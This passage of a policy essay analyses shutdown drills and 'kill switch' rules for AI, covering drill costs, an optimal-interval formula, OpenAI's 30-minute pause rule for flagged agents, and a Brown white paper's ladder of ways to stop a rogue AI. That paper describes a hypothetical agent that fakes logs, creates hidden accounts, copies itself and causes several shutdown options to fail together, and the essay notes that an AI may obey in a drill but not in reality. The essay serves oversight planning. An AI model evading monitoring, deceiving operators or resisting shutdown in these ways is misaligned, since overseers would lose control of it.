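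The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026). That goes well beyond the federal bill. But developers might have to demonstrate this only once, and neither summary includes an interval for repeating the demonstration or a requirement that hospitals, banks or other users test a fallback.

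These are proposals, and legislators could introduce bills on them no earlier than 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

The recommendations address the auditors' independence. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. The experts therefore want the state to license auditors, be able to revoke their licences, and consider assigning them to companies, much as FEMA sends its own evaluators to nuclear plants.

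The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, lets the companies choose who checks them. By 31 December each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Missing the deadline carries no penalty, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that standards for the companies' internal controls are due in January, which is after the deadline for hiring auditors. "Model safety" could include whether a company can switch a model off, but nothing published by early December commits the auditors to testing that.

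### Who could check the users?

An auditor inside an AI company can watch engineers shut a model down, but can't see whether a distant hospital still has its paper forms. McEachran urges organisations to have a plan for a shutdown, but none of these rules would require anyone to check whether they do.

The Kill Switch Act would require the developer to notify users after a shutdown order. The developer could easily test this by sending a practice notice once a year and counting how many users acknowledge it within an hour. The notice would probably miss some users, because companies often build a model into products that they sell under their own names. A hospital, for example, might learn only during the halt that its scheduling software contained the model.

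Inspectors who already visit the users are better placed to check the rest. Bank supervisors can demand continuity tests, and American hospitals must already hold two emergency exercises a year to take part in the government's insurance programmes. An inspector could ask a hospital to hold one of these without AI and watch part of it. Small firms have no such inspector, but most of them aren't essential during a halt.

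Random selection would make the work manageable. If inspectors picked 59 of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States at random, arrived unannounced and saw every one run a clinic by hand to a fixed standard, they could be 95% confident that at least 95% of all hospitals would have passed that day. This is the same calculation as before, but it measures the share of hospitals that are ready instead of the reliability of one fallback, so the tests don't have to be spread over 59 years. If three of the 59 failed, as many as 13% of hospitals, or about 750, might be unready.

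The sample would still miss anything the hospitals share, such as agency nurses whom several plan to call in, so inspectors would also have to compare the staffing plans.

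## What would drills cost, and how often should they be held?

Inspectors could watch 59 hospitals each run a clinic by hand without disrupting the rest of the country. Switching off AI across a whole sector or country would cost far more, so a government would have to decide how often such a drill is worth the money.

### The bill for one drill

Planning and staff time are the easiest costs to estimate. In the American TOPOFF exercises, officials rehearsed their response to terrorist attacks. The first, in 2000, lasted ten days and cost $3.5 million, according to GantNews. CIDRAP News' *Multistate exercise tests response to biological, radiological attacks* (2003) puts the second at an estimated $16 million for five days and more than 8,500 people. Relias Media's *TOPOFF exercise includes chemicals, airborne plague* gives about the same cost for the third, in 2005, which involved roughly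 10,000 people. The second and third exercises therefore cost about $1,600 to $1,900 per participant, which may not include everyone's pay.

Staff also finish less work during a drill without AI. In the insurance office described earlier, a clerk handles 100 claims a day with AI and 25 by hand, so two hours of practice a month loses the equivalent of an hour and a half of AI-assisted work. If that work is worth $50 an hour, a figure chosen for illustration, the loss is $900 per clerk per year, or $900 million for a million clerks.

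Switching off a service that the public uses costs much more. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the grounding of American flights on 13 November 2026, which lasted just over four hours, cost the economy "billions of dollars" (Claims Journal, *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost 'Billions of Dollars,' Duffy Says*, 2026). He had a reason to choose a large figure, since he was also asking for another $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. The investment firm Bernstein estimated a loss of $345 million or more for the four largest airlines (Vasile, *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars*, 2026). Both figures could be right, since Bernstein's leaves out the passengers and every other business.

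Internet shutdowns are the closest comparison to AI drills, since governments deliberately switch off a technology for large populations. The monitoring firm Top10VPN put the cost of 28 blackouts in 2025 at about $19.7 billion, according to Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). For roughly the same period, Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* estimates a GDP loss of about $83 million, some 1/240 as much, although it counted more shutdowns. The two organisations probably value an hour offline differently. Estimates of an AI drill's cost could be just as uncertain.

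Harm to patients is harder to price. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays, affected patient care in nearly 75% of attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the week of the attack in 2017, but that activity across the whole health service did not change significantly.

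Some of the harm from a ransomware attack falls on neighbouring hospitals that were not attacked, as *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* documents. At such hospitals, the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during an attack, according to a study by Pham and colleagues that *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* summarises. The numbers were probably small, since one survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%. Ransomware also takes away patient records without warning, whereas a drill would remove only the AI, on a date managers had chosen, so these cases are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

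A drill may also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Anyone who followed the news after the November grounding learned that one faulty router in El Dorado, Arkansas, could stop every flight in the country. If a public drill exposed a weakness like that, attackers would learn of it at the same time as the engineers who must repair it.

### Working out the best interval

Drilling too often wastes money, and drilling too rarely leaves faults hidden. Suppose each drill costs C, an emergency that requires the fallback happens v times a year, and hidden faults break the fallback r times a year. If the fallback is broken when the emergency comes, society loses an extra D. With a drill every T years, the drills cost C/T a year. The fallback is broken for about rT/2 of the time, as for any standby system, so the expected extra loss is v × rT/2 × D a year:

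yearly cost = C/T + v·r·T·D/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/T<sup>2</sup> + v·r·D/2, equals zero:

T = √(2C/(v·r·D))

Maintenance engineers already use this rule for alarms and safety valves. RCM Handbook's *Failure Finding Intervals* gives it in terms of the average time between failures instead of failure rates.

In this invented example, a national drill costs $5 billion, about 6% of what the United States produces in a day. An emergency comes once in 50 years (v = 0.02), a hidden fault develops once in ten years (r = 0.1), and a broken fallback adds $500 billion to the damage from an emergency. The best interval between drills is then √10, or about 3.2 years. Drills and expected losses each cost about $1.6 billion a year, for a total of $3.2 billion. Without drills, a fault would develop after ten years on average and the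 next emergency would come 50 years later, so the country would lose $500 billion every 60 years, or $8.3 billion a year.

The formula is accurate only when faults are rare between drills. *Optimal Maintenance Policy for a Technical System Subject to Hidden Faults* (Malinowski, 2021) derives exact equations, which also account for the chance that an emergency reveals the fault. The last column of the table uses these equations and assumes that repairs are free.

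| Change to the invented numbers | Simple formula | Exact equations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Emergencies are ten times rarer | 10 years | 17 years |
| Each drill has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion accident | 4.5 years | 5.5 years |
| A drill costs $1 billion | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |
| Everyday use reveals nine faults in ten | 10 years | 11 years |

The emergency rate matters most, but it is unknown because no country has ever needed an AI halt. If emergencies are ten times rarer than assumed, drilling every 17 years saves less than $0.2 billion a year compared with never drilling, so there is almost no case for a national drill. A moderate error in the interval matters less, because by the simple formula, drilling half or twice as often as is optimal raises the yearly cost by only a quarter.

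Accidents make drills more expensive, so they should be held less often. A drill can also leave the fallback broken, for example if staff don't reconnect it properly. Suppose this happens after one drill in twenty. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 0.05 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. Changing the interval between drills would hardly reduce this loss, and only a careful check after each drill would do so.

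The table's last row is modeled on protective relays, the devices that disconnect a faulty power line. In *Predicting the Optimum Routine Test Interval for Protective Relays*, Kumm, Weber and colleagues (1995) calculated that a relay without self-checks, which fails about once in 50 years, needs a test roughly every month. If tested every four months, it would be less reliable than a self-checking relay tested every 40 years. The researchers worked for a company that makes self-checking relays, but the same reasoning applies to an AI fallback that staff use every day.

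### Cheaper drills and what they miss

A government could rotate drills among regions. If ten regions each drilled every 3.2 years, one region would drill about every four months, and a fault in software that all ten share could be found within months. Spacing also helps when regions can stand in for each other. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, compares two identical standby machines, either of which can do the job alone. Testing them at evenly spaced times, instead of one right after the other, makes the average chance that both are broken about three-eighths lower.

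But a region that drills alone can send its patients elsewhere. Suppose each of the ten regions treats 1,000 emergency patients a day and has room for 1,050, but can treat only 850 without AI. During a regional drill, the other nine have 450 free places for the 150 patients left over. In a national halt, 1,500 patients would have nowhere to go. Ten successful regional drills would not reveal this shortage unless the organisers added up the patients each region had sent away. Rotating by sector has a similar problem, because a bank that drills while the telephone companies keep their AI does not find out how it would cope if they lost theirs too.

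Short drills cost less because staff can easily catch up on a few hours of postponed work. For the same reason, they reveal little about the effects of fatigue or growing backlogs.

Drilling at night or on a Sunday harms fewer people, but it tests the fallback on only a fraction of the usual work. Planners must also know which systems matter. Duffy said the government usually upgrades large air traffic facilities at night. It did the work in El Dorado by day because nobody expected such a remote site to affect the whole network.

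Real outages are the cheapest tests, since the disruption happens anyway. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the measurement firm Ookla counted the days on which user complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot exceeded ten times that service's median. There were six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the rise may reflect growth in users, because Ookla used a single median for the whole period. Even so, many firms now get several unannounced tests a year.

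To learn from these outages, a firm would need to prepare a short form in advance for recording which tasks stopped, what staff did instead and how long the work took. A manager could also forbid switching to a second AI supplier for the first hour. However, staff might just wait, since they expect the service to return. On 3 September 2026 Anthropic identified its fault within 15 minutes but took almost three hours to install the fix, according to Monitor. Most outages also leave other suppliers running. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to fail together that day.

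These savings can be misleading if nobody ever holds a larger drill. Suppose cheap drills can find only half of the hidden faults in the example, and the other half appear only when everything is off at once. On average, one of the missed faults would arise after 20 years, and the next emergency would come 50 years after that. The missed faults alone would cost $500 billion every 70 years, or $7.1 billion a year, which is most of the $8.3 billion a year that the country would lose with no drills. If cheap drills caught the faults they can find, the simple formula would give a full drill every 4.5 years instead of every 3.2.

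### Who should pay?

A firm that holds a drill pays for all of it, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Ransomware that disables one hospital also harms neighbouring hospitals and their patients, and so would a hospital failure during an AI halt.

In the invented example, suppose an industry would bear only a tenth of the $500 billion loss but had to pay the full $5 billion for each drill. By Malinowski's equations, its best interval between drills would be about 20 years, compared with fewer than four for society. His results also imply that, at these rates, testing is worth its cost only if the loss exceeds six times the cost of a drill, or $30 billion. An industry that would bear less than 6% of the damage would therefore save money by never drilling. Firms would still hold some voluntary drills, such as Wall Street's yearly test, because they lose business when their own systems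 fail, but they would hold too few.

A government could require drills and leave firms to pay, as the European Union does for banks' continuity tests. Firms would then look for cheap ways to comply and pass the cost on to customers through higher prices. That arrangement is reasonable for a bank but harder on a small hospital that can't raise its prices. If taxpayers paid for everything, firms would have little reason to keep costs down.

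A levy on AI developers to fund drills would charge the companies whose products create the need for a halt. American nuclear plants already pay fees for the federal evaluation of their emergency exercises. But developers don't decide how dependent a hospital becomes on AI, so a levy that covered every cost would reward users for discarding their fallbacks. It would be fairer for the levy to pay for planning, evaluation and help for public hospitals, and for profitable users to pay for their own staff time.

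### Would prevention be a better use of the money?

A critic could argue that a country should spend the money on making AI safer, because preventing an emergency avoids all of its damage, whereas a working fallback avoids only part. In the example, drills cost about $1.6 billion a year and leave expected extra losses of about the same amount. Spending that money on prevention instead would do as well only if it made emergencies about six times rarer, one in roughly 300 years instead of one in 50.

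That comparison favours drills because it counts only the extra damage from a broken fallback. If a halt would also cost $500 billion when every fallback worked, prevention would only need to reduce emergencies from one in 50 years to about one in 82. If loss of control could kill millions of people, the case for prevention would be much stronger.

Nobody knows whether $1.6 billion a year would reduce the risk by that much, whereas it is clear within days whether a drill has found a fault. Prevention also works only against specific causes. Research that keeps AI under control would not have stopped the US government from cutting off Anthropic's models in June, and a hospital that relied on them would still have needed its fallback. The emergency rate in the formula should therefore include every event that takes AI away for long enough to matter, which makes a country's best interval between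 drills shorter than it would be if rogue AI were the only risk.

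## What has been rehearsed for an AI halt, and what would a full programme need?

A government needs a drill before it can decide how often to repeat it. By December 2026, the public record included several discussions of an AI emergency, some shutdown rules inside AI companies, and two real stops that nobody had planned as tests.

### RAND's robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, players with no preparation acted as the US president's most senior security advisers. The scenario opens with a cyberattack by unknown attackers that has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the government learns that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, and that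 they have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving on Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw no way to do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have entered. In all four runs they also tried to shut down machines the attacker might control, and later they looked for ways to strike back at the AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic weapons.

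The players had no list of what to unplug, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They didn't know whether a coordinated shutdown was possible or how it would affect the economy. Some wanted physical switches built into machines, in case the attacker had taken over the software. They also asked for a communication channel with Beijing set up in advance, and for backup systems for finance, food and health care.

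The players asked for backups but did not practise running services such as hospitals on them, so the game did not test continuity capacity. Most of the discussion concerned stopping capacity, and the main finding was that the players thought the country had too little. The same gaps came up in all four groups, which makes the finding fairly solid. The game is weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would decide, because 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last group consisted entirely of current or former officials.

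The US government has also held tabletop exercises on a narrower subject, security incidents involving AI systems. CISA ran them with officials and AI companies in June and September 2024, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. The exercises dealt with who should tell whom after an attack, and did not involve shutting AI down.

### What the AI companies practise

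Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her it would happen within six to twelve months.

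The planning focuses on public and political backlash, mainly on educating members of Congress before they write new laws. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that teams discuss a range of scenarios, which the company doesn't treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may rehearse more than they tell reporters, but none of the reported planning tests whether they could stop a model or whether their customers could manage without one.

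*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing agents that its monitors flag. Detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system raises a concern. With another 30 minutes allowed for the pause, a dangerous agent could run for about an hour before anyone has to stop it. The rule covers training and evaluation runs that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI's flagship of summer 2026. In August OpenAI extended the monitoring to all tool use by Astra, a newer model that may have critical hacking ability. Monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20%.

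This rule is useful because it sets a default for when people are unsure. RAND's players argued about who was to blame before they could choose a response, whereas OpenAI's responders have to stop the agent if they can't settle the question in time. A government could write the same default into its rules for a halt, but it would need a higher threshold for raising the alarm, because a mistaken national halt could kill people, while a mistaken pause only delays some of a company's research.

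OpenAI has also stopped some of its AI in response to a real incident, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In its research clusters, it paused all runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reopened a limited, safer way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case when other work could resume, giving priority to safety research. Separately, it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August, four weeks after the breach came to light, a significant number of workloads were still off.

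OpenAI's pause took effect immediately but restarting took weeks, even though a single company controlled all the machines and could set its own priorities. A restart after a national halt would involve thousands of organisations with different views of what should come back first. The pause doesn't show whether essential services could keep running without AI, because no hospital or bank depended on the research.

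### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US order of 12 June against Anthropic's two newest models went further, because it stopped something that people outside the company were using. As a test of stopping capacity, its result was mixed. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises an article by the lawyer Alan Rozenshtein, reports that Anthropic complied within hours but cut off everyone instead of only foreign nationals, because it could not check users' nationality at scale. A government that wanted to exempt hospitals from a halt would face the same problem unless the provider already had a verified list of them.

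The order provided little evidence about continuity capacity. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, according to Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*. Forrester's *Total Recall* adds that most large firms had tried the model but not yet built it into their products. Some services also switched users to Anthropic's older models automatically. Gartner advised firms to pause work that couldn't tolerate a weaker model rather than accept the switch for every task, and warned that some processes might "fail back" to humans.

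Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days, but its return caused new problems. On Cosmic, a platform for managing websites and AI agents, customers' agents that had moved to the older Opus 4.8 stayed on it until someone switched them back by hand, according to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. The restored Fable 5 also had a new safety filter, which the Commerce Department's AI laboratory had tested, according to the law firm Steptoe. Some users then complained that the model refused more of their coding and biology questions. After a halt, an organisation may therefore find some of its tools still on old versions and others behaving differently, without having chosen either.

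| Event | Stopping capacity | Continuity capacity |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's game, 2025 | Discussed, and players found large gaps | Players asked for backups but used none |
| AI companies' "day after" planning, 2026 | No public evidence of a test | No public evidence of a test |
| OpenAI's research pause, 2026 | Real, on the company's own machines | Only for its own researchers |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 2026 | Real and fast, but too blunt | Barely, since close substitutes kept running |

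### Six ways to stop an AI, and how each can fail

Anthropic obeyed the June order, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, asks what American authorities could do if the people running a system couldn't or wouldn't turn it off. It ranks the options in a table, with the cheapest and most precise at the top.

| Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
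|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
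| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data-centre firms | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or it moves abroad |

One scenario in the paper rules out the first three actions. A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It creates new accounts for itself, so nobody has a full list of the accounts to revoke, and it sends the firm false logs. The model's developer can't help, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version.

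Some existing products are designed for the early part of this ladder. According to Axios, Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials agents need. In the Brown scenario, it would block only credentials that somebody had recorded.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly cut power to a rogue AI within the law, and that they would realistically have to go through the courts. Getting a court order could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). The emergency powers that Congress gave the energy secretary in 2015 concern threats to the grid itself, so they are poorly suited to a case where the grid is healthy and the danger comes from one of its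 customers.

Cutting a data centre's grid supply, even under a lawful order, might not stop its computers. In two recent events, data centres that had lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If a data centre holds 48 hours of diesel, officials who cut its grid supply on Monday morning would have to turn off the generators in person or wait until Wednesday for the fuel to run out.

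Six options may not make total failure very unlikely, because the agent could deliberately cause several to fail at once. It could steal the operator's passwords, fake the monitoring and deceive the managers who might order a shutdown. This is another case of the common-cause problem. Colgan and colleagues make this point without the arithmetic. If each option failed 30% of the time, independently, all six would fail together only about once in 1,400 attempts (0.3<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.0007), but an agent causing several failures at once would make that more likely.

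The paper deliberately covers a middle range of danger. In a catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and a power cut would not stop an agent that can move to new machines faster than anyone can issue an order. Between those cases, the legal and physical gaps matter a great deal. Officials could test most of them without using a dangerous AI, for example by asking a judge how long an order would take and asking a data-centre operator to show that its generators stay off.

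### A programme in stages

The table sets out a possible programme that starts with paperwork and ends with drills across whole regions. No government has adopted it, and the measures are suggestions.

| Stage | Measure | Abort rule | Outside witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of dependence | Share of essential tasks with a known AI tool, fallback and person in charge | Stop collecting if the list leaks | Sector inspector checks a random sample |
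| Tabletop with the real decision-makers | Time from first briefing to an order that the right operator accepts | Stop if anybody takes a message for a real one | National audit office |
| Timed switch-off of one service | Time from the order to the service's last answer | Switch back on if an essential user has no working fallback | Outside engineer with a customer's account |
| Working days without AI in one sector | Urgent work finished on time, and the backlog left over | End the drill if staff couldn't clear the backlog within a week | Sector supervisor |
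| Rotating regional halts | Requests for help from outside the region | End the drill if a real emergency begins or safety limits are passed | Inspectors from another region |
| Rehearsed restart | Tools still off, or on the wrong version, a week later | Switch a tool off again if its records don't match the paper ones | Laboratory that didn't build the model |

No stage should begin until participants have fixed the serious faults found in the previous one. Officials in Louisiana, Britain and Washington all learned of faults through an exercise but had not fixed most of them when the real emergency came.

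The inventory is hard to compile because much AI sits inside products that organisations buy for other reasons. Forrester advises firms to ask suppliers for a list of the AI models in each product. Gartner suggests ranking each use by how critical it is, how much it does without a person, how easily staff can reverse its actions and how much it depends on one model. A hospital would probably start with a tool that changes medicine orders by itself and leave a tool that drafts newsletters until last.

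Two teams working separately can estimate how many AI tools an inventory has missed. Suppose a hospital's computer department lists 60 tools and its ward staff list 50, with 40 on both lists. The ward staff found two-thirds of the department's tools. If they found the same share of all the hospital's tools, the total is about 75. The combined list has 70, so about five are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both teams are likely to overlook the same tools.

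The people who would sign the order should attend the tabletop in person, unlike the ministers in Switzerland's 2019 exercise. The Brown scenario would make a good script, with a judge, a data-centre operator and a power company taking part, because it forces the players to find a route through the courts under time pressure. The organisers should also tell the players what a halt would do to hospitals and banks after one day, three days and ten, since RAND's players asked for such estimates and had none.

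The first service to switch off should be one whose users can wait, such as an AI that answers general questions for a tax office. The witness sends it a question every minute from an ordinary account and notes when the answers stop. This checks the shutdown from the customer's side, because an engineer's report that the system is down may be wrong. The organisers can put one hospital on an exempt list and check that it keeps its access, because the June order failed on this kind of selection. In a separate test, a data-centre operator can move its customers out of one hall, cut the grid supply to it and confirm that staff can keep the generators from starting.

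Sector days should include every firm in the sector on the same date so that, for example, no bank can borrow another's analysts. The drills can start at two hours and grow to a full working week, which is long enough for holidays, illness and the end of a staff rota to affect staffing.

In a regional halt, hospitals, banks, telephone companies and utilities in one area switch off their AI at the same time. Neighbouring regions still help when safety requires it, but the witnesses count every transferred patient and borrowed worker as a failure of the fallback.

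Every drill ends with a restart, so staff will have practised restarting on a small scale long before a whole region has to do it. The region needs a written order of return, like the one OpenAI's researchers had, which put safety work first. If a model has changed during the halt, somebody outside the developer also needs to check it. The Commerce Department laboratory's test of Fable 5's new filter is a small precedent for such a check.

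### One day in a region's hospitals

Suppose a region's eight hospitals together see 1,000 emergency patients a day, with 50 arriving each hour from 8 am to midnight and 25 each hour overnight. With AI to draft notes, rank scans and suggest next steps, staff can treat 55 an hour by day and easily keep up at night. Judging by a simulated exercise, they could treat 45 an hour by day and 30 at night without AI. These numbers are invented, but a region could measure its own.

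| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Four weeks before | Staff process last week's cases on paper; ambulance crews and neighbouring regions learn the date |
| 7 am | Organisers count the staff and postpone the drill if too few have come |
| 8 am | Hospitals receive the order, check it by calling a printed number and switch off; witnesses note each tool's last output |
| 8 pm | The night shift takes over from paper records |
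| Midnight | The queue should reach its peak |
| 6 am | Clerks begin typing the paper records into the computer |
| 8 am | Tools return in groups |
| One week later | Witnesses look for tools that are still off or on the wrong version |

From 8 am, five more patients arrive each hour than the staff can treat. By midnight 80 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait about two hours and 40 minutes at the rate the night shift treats patients. The night shift cuts the queue to 40 by morning. After the AI returns, the queue shrinks by five patients an hour and clears at about 4 pm, or later if the same staff are typing up records.

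The organisers might set the abort limit at 120 people waiting, which would mean a four-hour wait at night. They would also stop the drill for a real emergency, such as a train crash. Any ward manager should be able to end the drill on their ward without asking permission, and the witness should record when and why. An early end on one ward would count as a finding, and the rest of the drill would continue.

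In the first such drill, the AI that reads scans and blood tests could keep running, with its output hidden from the ward staff. A doctor in another room would see its warnings and step in if the ward had missed something dangerous. The number of interventions would be a measure of how much the staff had been relying on the tool. This protection would not work with an AI that reads doctors' notes, because it receives nothing while the notes are on paper. Wards that use such an AI would need an extra experienced nurse to check on patients.

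The same gap determines the order in which tools can return. Scan-reading tools can come back at once because they need only the scan, but a tool that advises on medicines has to wait until clerks have entered every dose from the past 24 hours and a second person has checked the entries.

One drill can't show whether care became more dangerous. Suppose a serious error normally harms one patient in 1,000 and the drill doubles that rate. Among 1,000 patients treated that day, the region would expect two errors, but there would be a 14% chance of seeing none (e<sup>−2</sup>). If the rate hadn't changed, the chance of seeing two or more would be 26%. The witnesses should therefore measure things that affect many patients, such as the time before a doctor reads an urgent scan or the share of medicine checks that staff skip.

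The drill is also much easier than a long halt. Each extra day would add 40 patients to the queue, so after a week 280 people would be waiting at 8 am. At midnight on the seventh day, 320 would be waiting. The night shift would treat 240 of them by 8 am, and the last of the other 80 would wait until nearly 10 am. In practice, many would give up or travel elsewhere. To keep the queue from growing during the day, the hospitals would need about 11% more staff (50 ÷ 45 ≈ 1.11) for as long as the halt lasted. This is the drill's most useful result, because a health ministry can compare it with the number of people it could call in.

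### Objections

A programme like this never takes AI away from the whole country at once. The eight hospitals might manage because the firm that delivers their medicines still uses AI to plan its routes from an office 300 kilometres away. Counting outside help catches the cases that somebody notices, and a national tabletop exercise can add up the regions' shortages on paper. Only a national drill or a real halt would reveal dependencies that nobody knows about.

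Pausing some AI may also be too dangerous, and cyber defence is the strongest case. According to Red Hot Cyber, about 200 selected organisations had access to Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws, and they lost it overnight under the June order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that dozens of prominent security leaders warned the order might weaken American cyber defences. Some players in each of RAND's four runs thought they would need AI to defend against AI. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon.

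Early drills could reasonably leave these tools on, but the exemption needs limits. Exempting every firm with a security team would leave most of the country's AI running. The government should know which organisations are exempt, which models they use and which isolated machines run them. In an emergency, the exempt model might be the one that has escaped, so defenders also need to practise without it on a simulated network.

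A capable AI system might behave differently in a drill than in a real shutdown, so obeying in a drill is weak evidence that it would obey in a real one.

Dependence on AI may still be too shallow to justify the effort. In June, firms lost two of the world's most powerful models and mostly carried on, and the September outages of several chatbots caused little trouble. Regional halts are therefore hard to justify now, since a hospital that uses AI mainly for drafting letters would learn little from one. The inventory, the tabletop and the timed switch-off are easier to justify because they are inexpensive and would show when dependence deepens. A government could decide in advance that, for example, a sector will begin its days without AI once tests show that its staff can finish less than 90% of their urgent work by hand. Waiting also has a drawback, because the people who remember how to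 do the work without AI will keep retiring.

Drills may also make a halt look easier than it would be. A minister who hears that eight hospitals coped for a day might order a halt too readily, or promise the public that it would be painless. Witnesses could therefore publish each result with a list of what the drill left out and an estimate for a longer halt, such as the wait of nearly ten hours above.

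The programme could also mislead because everyone in it cooperates. Hospitals agree to take part, and providers switch off their models when asked. Finishing every stage would not show that a country could stop copies of models on private computers. Curi notes that experts doubt whether turning off all AI systems is feasible.
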